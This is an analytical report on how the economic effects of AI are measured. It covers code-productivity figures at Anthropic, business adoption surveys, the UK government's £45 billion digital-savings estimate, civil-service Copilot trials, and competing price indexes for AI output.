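Software companies have precise figures for the volume of code they produce because they can count lines automatically. Claude writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's share-listing documents of October 2026, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). That percentage could be the same whether the company had gained a great deal or nothing. For example, if a team's engineers still write 100 useful lines a day and Claude adds 900 that nobody needs, Claude writes 90% of the code but the team gains nothing.

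Anthropic also publishes code per person. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this means for the output of a researcher. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under the same kind of formula as in METR's example, the gain is the square root of the increase in code:

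*8^0.5 = 2.83.*

Kwa's result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other research, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce that much code.

The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and its square root to 2.1. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. With both adjustments, the gain is between 1.84 and 2.08. His best guess is about 2.5, partly because code per person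 rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI development, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because AI development also depends on computing power. Under one rule of thumb he cites, a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output would speed up AI development by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

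The figures for this one company in the first half of 2026 therefore vary more than fourfold:

| What the figure measures | Increase |
|---|---:|
| Code merged per contributor per day | 8 times |
| Output, as the median employee estimated it | 4 times |
| Researcher's output from coding tools, in Kwa's best guess | about 2.5 times |
| Overall pace of AI development, according to Anthropic | well short of 2 times |

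Epoch AI, a research group, asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours. This measure is better than counting lines of code because a change doesn't score higher just for being wordy. But in METR's terms it measures uplift on new tasks, so it includes work that nobody would have done without AI.

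### What executives report

Executives can see results across a whole company, but they usually have no comparison group without AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US executives. The main round, in November and December 2025, produced 603 responses, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026). On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity and expected further gains.

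Executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. Bove (2026) explains in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* that the measured gains came from indicators such as company revenue. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects "a delay in revenue realizations". For example, a company might use AI to design a product in half the usual time but not sell any until the following year. Its executives would notice the faster design work before revenue per employee changed.

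This explanation fits their finding that the gains come mainly from innovation and demand rather than from cutting costs, since new products take time to earn money. But the executives may also be overestimating AI's effect, as METR's developers did, or their companies may be passing savings on to customers through lower prices, which would hold revenue down. If the delay is the main cause, measured gains should catch up at the same companies over the next few years. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a summary from August 2026, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues still describe measured gains as lagging behind perceived ones.

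In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 70% of firms were using AI, but 80% reported that it had had no effect on their productivity, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). The executives surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years.

A firm's productivity can rise only slightly even when some of its workers become much more productive. If an AI assistant raises output by 15% for staff who do a tenth of a company's work, the company's output rises by about 1.5%, and only if the rest of the company can use the extra work. For example, when support agents solve problems faster, the company benefits financially only if it hires fewer agents, attracts more customers or gives the agents other useful work.

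### A study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper reporting that a large company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes, and the best scientists appeared to benefit most. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and Cui and colleagues cited it as evidence that AI can help the most productive workers more than others. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor disowned it too. Although the reported design was stronger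 than that of most studies of AI at work, the paper's figures should not be used in any estimate of AI's effect on science, because the data can't be trusted.

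## Digitisation and automation reported as AI: business surveys and British public-sector savings

To turn a gain measured at one company into an estimate for a whole economy, economists need to know how many firms use AI. Suppose all firms are the same size and AI raises output by 10% at those that use it. Total output then rises by 0.5% if 5% of firms use AI, and by 5% if 50% do. Published adoption rates are even further apart than these two rates, largely because surveys ask different questions.

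### How the question changes the adoption rate

In the technology module of its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms about five technologies separately. For 2016 to 2018, about 3% of firms reported using AI, 2% robotics, 20% dedicated equipment (machines that carry out a fixed task automatically), 34% cloud computing and 40% specialised software.

The bureau asked about each technology separately, so we can work out how a broader label would have changed the result. Counting robotics as AI would have given a rate between 3% and 5%, depending on how many firms used both. Adding specialised software, under a label such as "AI and automation", would have raised the rate to at least 40%, more than ten times the 3% for AI alone.

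The bureau also runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects answers every two weeks. The bureau added a question about AI in September 2023 and changed it in late 2025. The table compares the bureau's two surveys with the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

| Survey | Period | What counted | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Census technology module | 2016–18 | AI, listed separately from robotics, equipment, software and cloud computing | about 3% |
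| Census biweekly survey | September 2023 | AI used in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% |
| Census biweekly survey | Autumn 2025 | The same | about 10% |
| Census biweekly survey | End of 2025 | AI used in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions" | about 17% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published 2026 | AI use reported by executives | about 70% |

A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no under the old wording, because the chatbot didn't help to make bread, but it should answer yes under the new wording. Most of the jump from 10% to 17% came within weeks of the change, so it mainly reflects the question. The new wording is better for finding out how many firms use AI at all, but treating both sets of answers as one series makes the change in wording look like a surge in AI use.

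Surveys of executives can define AI even more broadly, to include robotics and all machine learning. A car factory with welding robots and a bank with a ten-year-old credit-scoring model would both count as using AI, even if neither had adopted anything new.

Adoption rates also depend on how a survey weights firms. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that larger firms in the biweekly survey are generally more likely to use AI. Most firms are small, so a survey that counts every firm equally will give a lower rate than one that gives more weight to large employers. In a hypothetical economy, 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 500 each. If 5% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 10.5% of firms, but those firms employ 52% of the workers. The share of workers is usually more useful for estimating AI's effect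 on output.

Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. Soto and colleagues cite survey evidence that use remains shallow even where many firms report using it. A company where one employee drafts a weekly email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

### Firms that use AI without knowing it

Surveys can also miss AI inside ordinary software. A shop owner whose accounting package uses machine learning may think of it only as accounting software and answer that the shop doesn't use AI.

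This error can distort growth as well as the level. Suppose 30 out of 100 firms use software with machine learning in it, but only 10 of their owners know. The survey reports 10%. The software companies then label the same products "AI-powered", and another 10 owners notice. The measured rate doubles to 20%, although the true rate is still 30%, so the survey understates AI use at both dates. Some of the growth in reported adoption since ChatGPT's release may have this cause, because suppliers now advertise AI more prominently.

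Asking firms about particular uses would reduce the problem, because a firm is more likely to know whether its software reads invoices automatically than whether the software uses machine learning to do it. The bureau would still have to decide which of those uses count as AI.

### Where Britain's £45 billion came from

One of the best-known figures in British technology policy covers a similar mixture of technologies. It comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025. The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. The review estimated that the public sector was missing "over £45 billion per year of unrealised savings and productivity benefits", which it said could be achieved through "full potential digitisation".

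The review's summary of the savings lists "AI-driven automation of manual tasks" among the main opportunities, alongside simpler processes, cheaper digital channels and automated checks for fraud. The main text attributes the "vast majority" of the benefits to "reducing manual processes for public servants" and doesn't mention AI there.

Ministers later divided the total into three parts, which add up to £46 billion, in an answer of 1 April 2025 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The illustrations in the table show the kind of change involved and are not items from the government's calculation.

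| Source of the benefit | £ billion a year | Share | Illustration |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Automating routine tasks | 36 | 78% | Staff no longer copy details from one system into another |
| Moving services online | 4 | 9% | Drivers renew a licence on a website instead of by post |
| Reducing fraud through digital checks | 6 | 13% | Software compares a benefit claim with tax records |

The estimated £4 billion saving from moving services online doesn't depend on AI. Long before chatbots, the UK government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) estimated that putting central government's transactions online could save the government and service users £1.7–1.8 billion a year. That estimate covered far fewer services than the 2025 one, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

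### How officials calculated it

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method in a letter to the House of Commons committee that oversees the department. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that officials started with an internal analysis of central government, the National Health Service (NHS) and the police, then scaled up the results to the whole public sector. In the letter, Clark set no date for achieving the benefits, which she expected "over the long term".

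The £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. Adding the other two parts makes the range £46 billion to £82 billion, or about 4% to 7% of £1.15 trillion. This is probably why the review described the benefits as 4–7% of public spending.

Scaling up assumes that other public services resemble the ones studied. If analysts find that routine paperwork takes up 30% of staff time in a tax office, and apply that figure to a council whose employees mostly care for elderly people or collect rubbish, they will overestimate the council's savings. Adjusting for the kinds of jobs in each organisation would help. The ministerial answer described the work as "detailed" and "bottom-up", but it gave no breakdown by department, although the question had asked for one.

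For the analysis, officials also had to judge which tasks could be automated. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* describes figures that Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials had classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the Civil Service's most junior grade, as routine. The article says this work "therefore could be automated with AI". But the department's methodology note, which Verdict quotes, says the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility of automating them using existing AI capabilities".

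Routine work and work suited to AI overlap but are not the same. Calculating a pension from a person's age and contributions is routine, and ordinary software has done it for decades. Sorting letters by subject is also routine, but a language model may do it much better than fixed rules. Other routine tasks, such as checking that a visitor has signed in, may not be worth automating.

In an invented example, a department pays £100 million for administrative work, of which 62% is routine. If software could do half of the routine work, the potential saving is £31 million. If only half of that saving needs AI, AI accounts for £15.5 million, a quarter of the £62 million that a reader might attribute to it from the headline.

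### What the savings owe to AI

The review's examples include both AI and ordinary software. The tax authority, HMRC, used an AI-assisted tool to simplify more than 900 pages of tax guidance, and expected the change to cut related phone calls by 30%. The police use a service that retrieves a driver's licence photograph on a handheld device. According to the review, this makes roadside checks up to 66% faster and has saved more than 500,000 police hours. As the review describes it, the service looks up a record, which requires a good connection between two databases but no AI.

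In many cases, either technology could do the job. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but case workers then have to re-enter the information in several older systems. The government could connect those systems, or leave them as they are and have an AI agent copy the information across. The agent would save all the time spent on retyping, but connecting the systems might save just as much, though the agent could be cheaper or quicker to introduce. The share of the £36 billion to credit to AI therefore depends on whether AI is compared with doing nothing or with connecting the systems, and the published breakdown doesn't specify which.

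The government described the £45 billion in different ways. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it a "jackpot", and he began his statement in UK Parliament's *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (2025) with what AI could do for the economy. In its launch announcement, the UK government blamed the missed savings on "old and outdated technology". In May 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the benefits would come from "digital transformation across the public sector", according to Parallel Parliament.

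In November 2025 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, used the figure while defending the government's planned digital identity scheme. An MP had argued that the scheme's first use, checking people's right to work, would not save money. Murray replied that there were potentially £45 billion of savings "from embedding technology—AI and other uses—into Government process", according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025).

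Neither Kyle nor Murray credited the whole sum to AI in these statements. Some of the press did, including Fudzilla in *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025). They had some basis for this, because the review mentioned AI-driven automation. Computer Weekly also reports that Clark's letter included an estimate that AI could reduce "current baseline spend" by 31%. AI was part of the government's case from the beginning, but the published breakdown gives no separate amount for it.

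In a later estimate, the government did try to isolate the savings from AI. In 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) used a large language model to read 200,000 Civil Service job descriptions and identify more than 1.5 million tasks. The model then scored how far current AI tools could assist with or automate each task. Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework* reports that this analysis identified potential savings of £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains.

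This method suits an estimate of AI's potential better than a count of routine tasks does, because it assesses AI directly. But job descriptions contain little information about how long each task takes or how much checking the AI's work would need, and the model scores each task without testing whether AI can do it. The estimate also covers only the Civil Service, a small part of the public sector, so the gap between £6.3 billion and £45 billion doesn't show that the earlier figure was too high.

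### What happened when civil servants used AI

Trials with real staff provide more direct evidence. In the last three months of 2024, GDS gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. In GDS's June 2025 report, participants said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

That is about 6% of a working day of 7 hours and 24 minutes, which would be worth about £59 million a year in staff time to a department with a wage bill of £1 billion. As at a company, that time is worth something only if the department then needs fewer staff or gives them other useful work. Participants also estimated the 26 minutes themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's trial with software developers showed.

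The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of the same assistant over the same three months, with about 1,000 licences. It published its evaluation in August 2025. Most users were satisfied, and many reported saving time. But the evaluators found no robust evidence that these savings had made the department more productive. They said that measuring productivity had not been a main aim and that they had limited data on it, so the result doesn't show that the assistant had no effect.

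The department also observed some people doing set tasks with and without the assistant. Those with it summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was very small. They produced presentation slides faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. An average of minutes saved would hide these differences and count the faster slides as a gain, even if a colleague later had to correct them.

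Both trials tested an assistant from 2024, and later tools may do better. They also tested only one use of AI. A system that handles a whole application could save much more than an assistant that helps an official write about it.

### Parliament's doubts and the government's replies

At a committee hearing in March 2025, the government's former head of AI, Laura Gilbert, called the method behind the £45 billion savings figure "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some large, easy savings, then many small ones that might not justify the effort. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told the same committee that AI had become "synonymous with savings", and that traditional digital processes and better design could also save money. In October 2025, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, questioned the size of the figure because most government spending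 goes on salaries and infrastructure.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in its final report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), which used the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving from digitisation" as an example of hype. It argued that such projections damage the government's credibility and "confuse and demoralise civil servants". The committee was criticising over-optimism about digitisation as a whole, rather than the practice of crediting AI with savings from other technology.

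When an MP asked why the £45 billion of savings did not appear in the Treasury's June 2025 spending plans, a Treasury minister replied that the figure was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). That is reasonable, since a budget should include only savings that departments expect to make within its period, but it also means that the figure should not be read as a forecast.

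Checking progress will be difficult. HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims platforms and transformation* (2026) reports that the government plans to start by tracking the digital efficiencies that central departments have identified by the end of the spending review period. It would also have to subtract the cost of the technology to find the net benefit. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government said in October 2026 that its financial systems did not allow it to publish each department's annual spending on digital transformation, and it promised only to consider improving this "over time".

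The Treasury does publish total savings, which could easily be mistaken for progress towards the £45 billion. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £16 billion for that financial year. About £7.2 billion of this was "savings", a category that includes cancelled plans and lower demand. The other £9.2 billion was "efficiencies", where departments spent less without producing less, or produced more for the same money. The health department accounted for 69% of the efficiencies. This total would include money a hospital saved by negotiating a lower price for bandages as well as money it saved by using AI to schedule operations.

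## The falling price of AI: better methods, cheaper chips or competition

An AI model of a given ability costs far less to use than it did two years ago. Prices fall when AI methods improve, when chips get cheaper, or when sellers accept thinner profits, but people often treat the drop as a measure of how fast methods are improving. Economists also use these prices to estimate how much AI a country produces, and their results for the same year can differ more than tenfold.

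### Price per token and price per answer

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, especially reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps first. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per question, while a new one costs $1 per million and uses 8,000. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the cost of an answer has fallen by only 20%, from 1 cent to 0.8 cents.

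To allow for this, researchers choose a benchmark (a standard test with known answers) and track the cost of reaching a fixed score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

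The fall in that example was unusually fast. Roodman estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of a given score across five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

The price falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a score, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the 13-fold fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

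### How fast the cost of a benchmark score falls

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the causes of the falling price. The researchers collected prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and used the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of a complete run. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix faults in real software.

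For each benchmark they fitted the equation

*log(cost of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years.*

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger increase in the logit than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. For GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

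The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download and run.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
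| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a factor of 1, which would mean no fall. The rate also depends on performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

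The whole 5-to-10 range is below Roodman's 13-fold estimate, but the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the estimates may be consistent.

### Dividing the fall between three causes

Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore assume that the price of open-weight models falls only because of better technology. They divide that fall by the improvement in chips, which they put at 30% a year, and credit the rest to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that achieve the same performance with less computation. They estimate the effect of competition by comparing the fall in price for open-weight models with the fall for all models.

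The table applies this method to their published figures.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The factors multiply to give the total, apart from rounding, so the fall can be divided into shares by using their logarithms, which add up. By this measure, algorithmic progress accounts for about 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond but only 48% on AIME. Crediting the whole AIME fall to better methods would put algorithmic progress at 11.7-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

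The estimate of algorithmic progress is a remainder, like total factor productivity, so any error in the other factors changes it. The hardware figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis whose title describes a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which is a slightly larger change (a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.3). Using 1.3 would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress to about 3.5 or 3.6.

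Another problem with the hardware figure, which could matter more, is that measures of chip performance often count only arithmetic speed, although running a large model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If arithmetic speed understates the improvement in chips' value for money by the same ratio, the estimate of algorithmic progress would fall from 3.2 to about 1.8. The true correction is probably smaller, because better chips can also cost more and these figures come from a later period.

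### Do open-weight models remove profit margins?

The method works even if hosts make a profit, as long as their margins stay the same. A host that always adds 20% to its costs will lower its prices as fast as its costs fall. But if profit fell from 40% of the price to 10% over a year, the price would fall by a factor of 1.5 with no change in technology, and the estimate of algorithmic progress should be 2.1 instead of 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues have no data on hosts' margins, so they can't rule out such a fall.

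In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) attributes almost none of the fall in token prices to chips and about 104% of it to a residual, which Du describes as software and architectural innovation. (A share can exceed 100% when another factor has pushed costs up.) But the residual would also include any cut in profit margins caused by competition. Du finds that competition began driving prices down faster in May 2024, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market with very low prices. The price history contains only 62 observations, too few to separate these causes reliably.

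Another assumption is that open-weight models improve about as fast as closed ones. They seem to follow closely, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the best closed model's lead growing from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. If closed models were improving faster because of methods their developers kept secret, some of the fall in price attributed to competition would be due to algorithmic progress.

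The result is most sensitive to which models the sample includes. When it includes every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year (interval 0.6 to 2.4). That is less than the improvement in chips, so the same method would imply that algorithms had become worse. On AIME, the estimate of algorithmic progress falls from 3.3 to 1.9.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also design models for speed and for abilities these tests don't measure. A model that is poor value on a science test may be excellent value for translation, so leaving it out is reasonable. But leaving out poor-value models also makes the fall in price look steeper, because a later model stays in the sample only if no earlier one beat it on both score and cost, and the first models had no earlier ones to be compared with. The threefold estimate is best understood as the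 rate of progress among the best-value models on two tests.

They also say their estimate is similar to a separate finding that AI models became 3.1 times as energy-efficient, after allowing for better hardware. That gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year. It supports the view that algorithms are improving quickly, but it is closer to the lower estimates.

### Higher scores that cost more

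Prices also affect how we should interpret gains in benchmark scores. If a new model scores higher because it does ten times as much computing per question, its users get better answers but also pay for the extra computing.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast benchmark scores rose over time, first without adjusting for cost and then among models that cost the same to run. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it. A score starting at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending per run. On the other two benchmarks, the share was between 15% and 20%.

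These are associations, and they depend on the sample. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost did not change the trend, though seven models are too few to show much.

The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, while the cost of matching any earlier score fell. A company can cut its AI budget sharply if it only wants last year's performance, but may need to increase it if it always buys the best model.

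### Turning spending into output

To estimate how much AI a country produces, economists divide spending by a price index, called a deflator. If spending on bread doubles and the price of a loaf halves, people are buying four times as much bread. This is harder to do for AI because economists have to decide what counts as the same product when they compare prices over time.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing rose by 142% in 2025, from $90 billion to $219 billion. They used data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of chip had run, then multiplied those hours by the chip's rental price. This method puts a value on computing even when a company uses its own chips or offers its AI for free.

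About half of the computing, they assume, goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. To build a deflator for this half, they used weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. They grouped the models by performance and followed the cheapest one in each group. The price per token fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold. But the models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by a factor of

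*35 ÷ 2.2 = 16,*

or about 94% a year.

With this deflator, inference output grew by 3,754% in 2025. Training output grew by 788%, using a separate deflator based on how much less computing it takes to train a model of the same quality. Korinek and McKelvey average the two to get their headline growth of 2,271%, so output was almost 24 times as high as in 2024.

The choice of average also affects the result. A simple average gives great weight to the fastest-growing product. The Fisher index, which US statisticians use for GDP, also accounts for how cheap that product has become. For the same two growth rates and an even split of spending, it would give growth of about 1,750%.

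Korinek and McKelvey also measure spending at the cost of computing but adjust it with a deflator based on selling prices, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. They think this assumption is reasonable because margins on inference appear to be modest. But if competition had cut prices 2.5-fold in a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' AIME figures, the cost of producing an answer would have fallen only 6.4-fold, and inference output would have grown about 15-fold instead of 39-fold.

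### One year's spending, seven price indexes

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) builds several price indexes from OpenRouter data for February 2024 to October 2026. Its quality-adjusted (hedonic) index uses a regression to estimate what a model with fixed characteristics, including capability, speed and how much text it can handle at once, would cost at different times. The index gives more weight to heavily used models. It fell by 71% a year.

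The average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the prices of individual models, giving more weight to the most used, and found that they rose by about 11% a year. This was partly because low introductory prices ended for two popular models. The quality-adjusted fall therefore came from new models that offered more for the money, while sellers rarely cut the prices of existing ones.

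Other quality-adjusted indexes fall more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks to estimate that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Half of the fall occurred in two months when important new models arrived, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

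Adjusted for capability, the price per token of leading AI models fell by 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, according to a preliminary index in Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), *Is Software Eating the World?* The index covers only leading models from a few companies.

Estimates of output growth depend heavily on the choice of price index. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending in 2025 was 2.42 times its 2024 level. If the price fell by 94%, each dollar bought about 17 times as much, so output rose to about 40 times its earlier level (2.42 ÷ 0.06). The table repeats this calculation for the other indexes, applying each to all of the spending.

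| Price index | Yearly price change | Output in 2025 (2024 = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheapest model in each performance group, adjusted for longer answers | −94% | 40 |
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman's 13-fold fall) | −92% | 31 |
| Quality-adjusted, weighted by use | −71% | 8 |
| Quality-adjusted list prices | −40% | 4 |
| Leading models only, adjusted for capability | −38.5% | 4 |
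| Average price customers paid per token | −17% | 3 |
| Prices of the same models over time, weighted by use | +11% | 2 |

The first row is higher than Korinek and McKelvey's own total because they apply the 94% fall only to inference. The indexes also cover different periods, so none of these results is a complete estimate for 2025.

### Choosing an index

The indexes based on the cheapest model are most useful for someone who wants to know when AI will become affordable for a particular job. A hospital that was satisfied with how a 2024 model summarised patients' notes can look for the cheapest model that does as well today. But using such an index for the whole economy assumes that every customer's costs fell as quickly as the index, although many customers stay with a familiar model or pay extra for the best one.

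An index weighted by use is therefore a better starting point for measuring national output. But Zhang and colleagues' data come from developers who can switch models easily, and exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people using chatbot apps.

The average price per token can show how much text customers got for their money, but not whether the text was better. An index that follows the same models over time shows whether sellers changed their prices, but misses the gains from switching to a new model. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this approach for software in its consumer price index. Applied to AI, it would miss most of the quality-adjusted fall in prices.

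Quality adjustment needs a reliable measure of quality, but benchmark scores provide only a rough one. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated price fall became much smaller under two of the three statistical methods. For example, a yearly fall of 55% became one of 33%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and researchers can disagree about that even when they agree on the ranking.

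Bontadini and colleagues have a related problem. They divide each model's price by its score on Epoch AI's capability index, whose zero is arbitrary, like zero on the Celsius scale. One well-known model scores 130 and a later one 150, but that doesn't mean the later model is 15% more capable. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but shrink the estimated fall in price.

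Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what customers want. The data were too limited to establish whether the quality-adjusted price had fallen. They covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of the cheapest available performance, so this result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall.

### "AI GDP" and economic value

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP", as if all AI computing took place on an island with its own economy. The island sells AI services and invests in training new models, and it imports electricity and human labour. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. They put this at $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

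After adjusting for quality, AI GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025, reaching $31 trillion in 2023 prices. That is roughly what the AI output of 2025 would have cost in 2023, but nobody would have bought so much of it at those prices. The figure therefore can't be compared with ordinary GDP or added to it, even though it is about as large as the annual output of the US economy.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's improvement would have added 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if it had passed directly into the goods and services people buy. They present this as an upper bound, and say they are not claiming that mismeasured AI output is currently large enough to change the main GDP figures materially.

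Their most important caveat is that higher benchmark scores may not mean more economic value. They write that models do well on tests but are only starting to become broadly useful, and that people often use a more powerful model than a task needs. They argue that the growth would be extraordinary even if their quality adjustment were somewhat too large. That is reasonable as a description of what AI systems could do, since the amount of computing alone more than tripled in 2025.

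The value of AI to customers could have grown much less than a quality-adjusted index implies, or in some cases more. A shop that uses AI to sort its emails gains nothing when a new model scores higher in PhD-level physics, although by the index's measure it is getting more AI for its money. But if a small improvement makes a model reliable enough to handle customers' refunds without an employee checking each one, the shop could gain far more than you would expect from the change in the model's benchmark score.

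## How much of US economic growth in 2025 and 2026 came from AI investment

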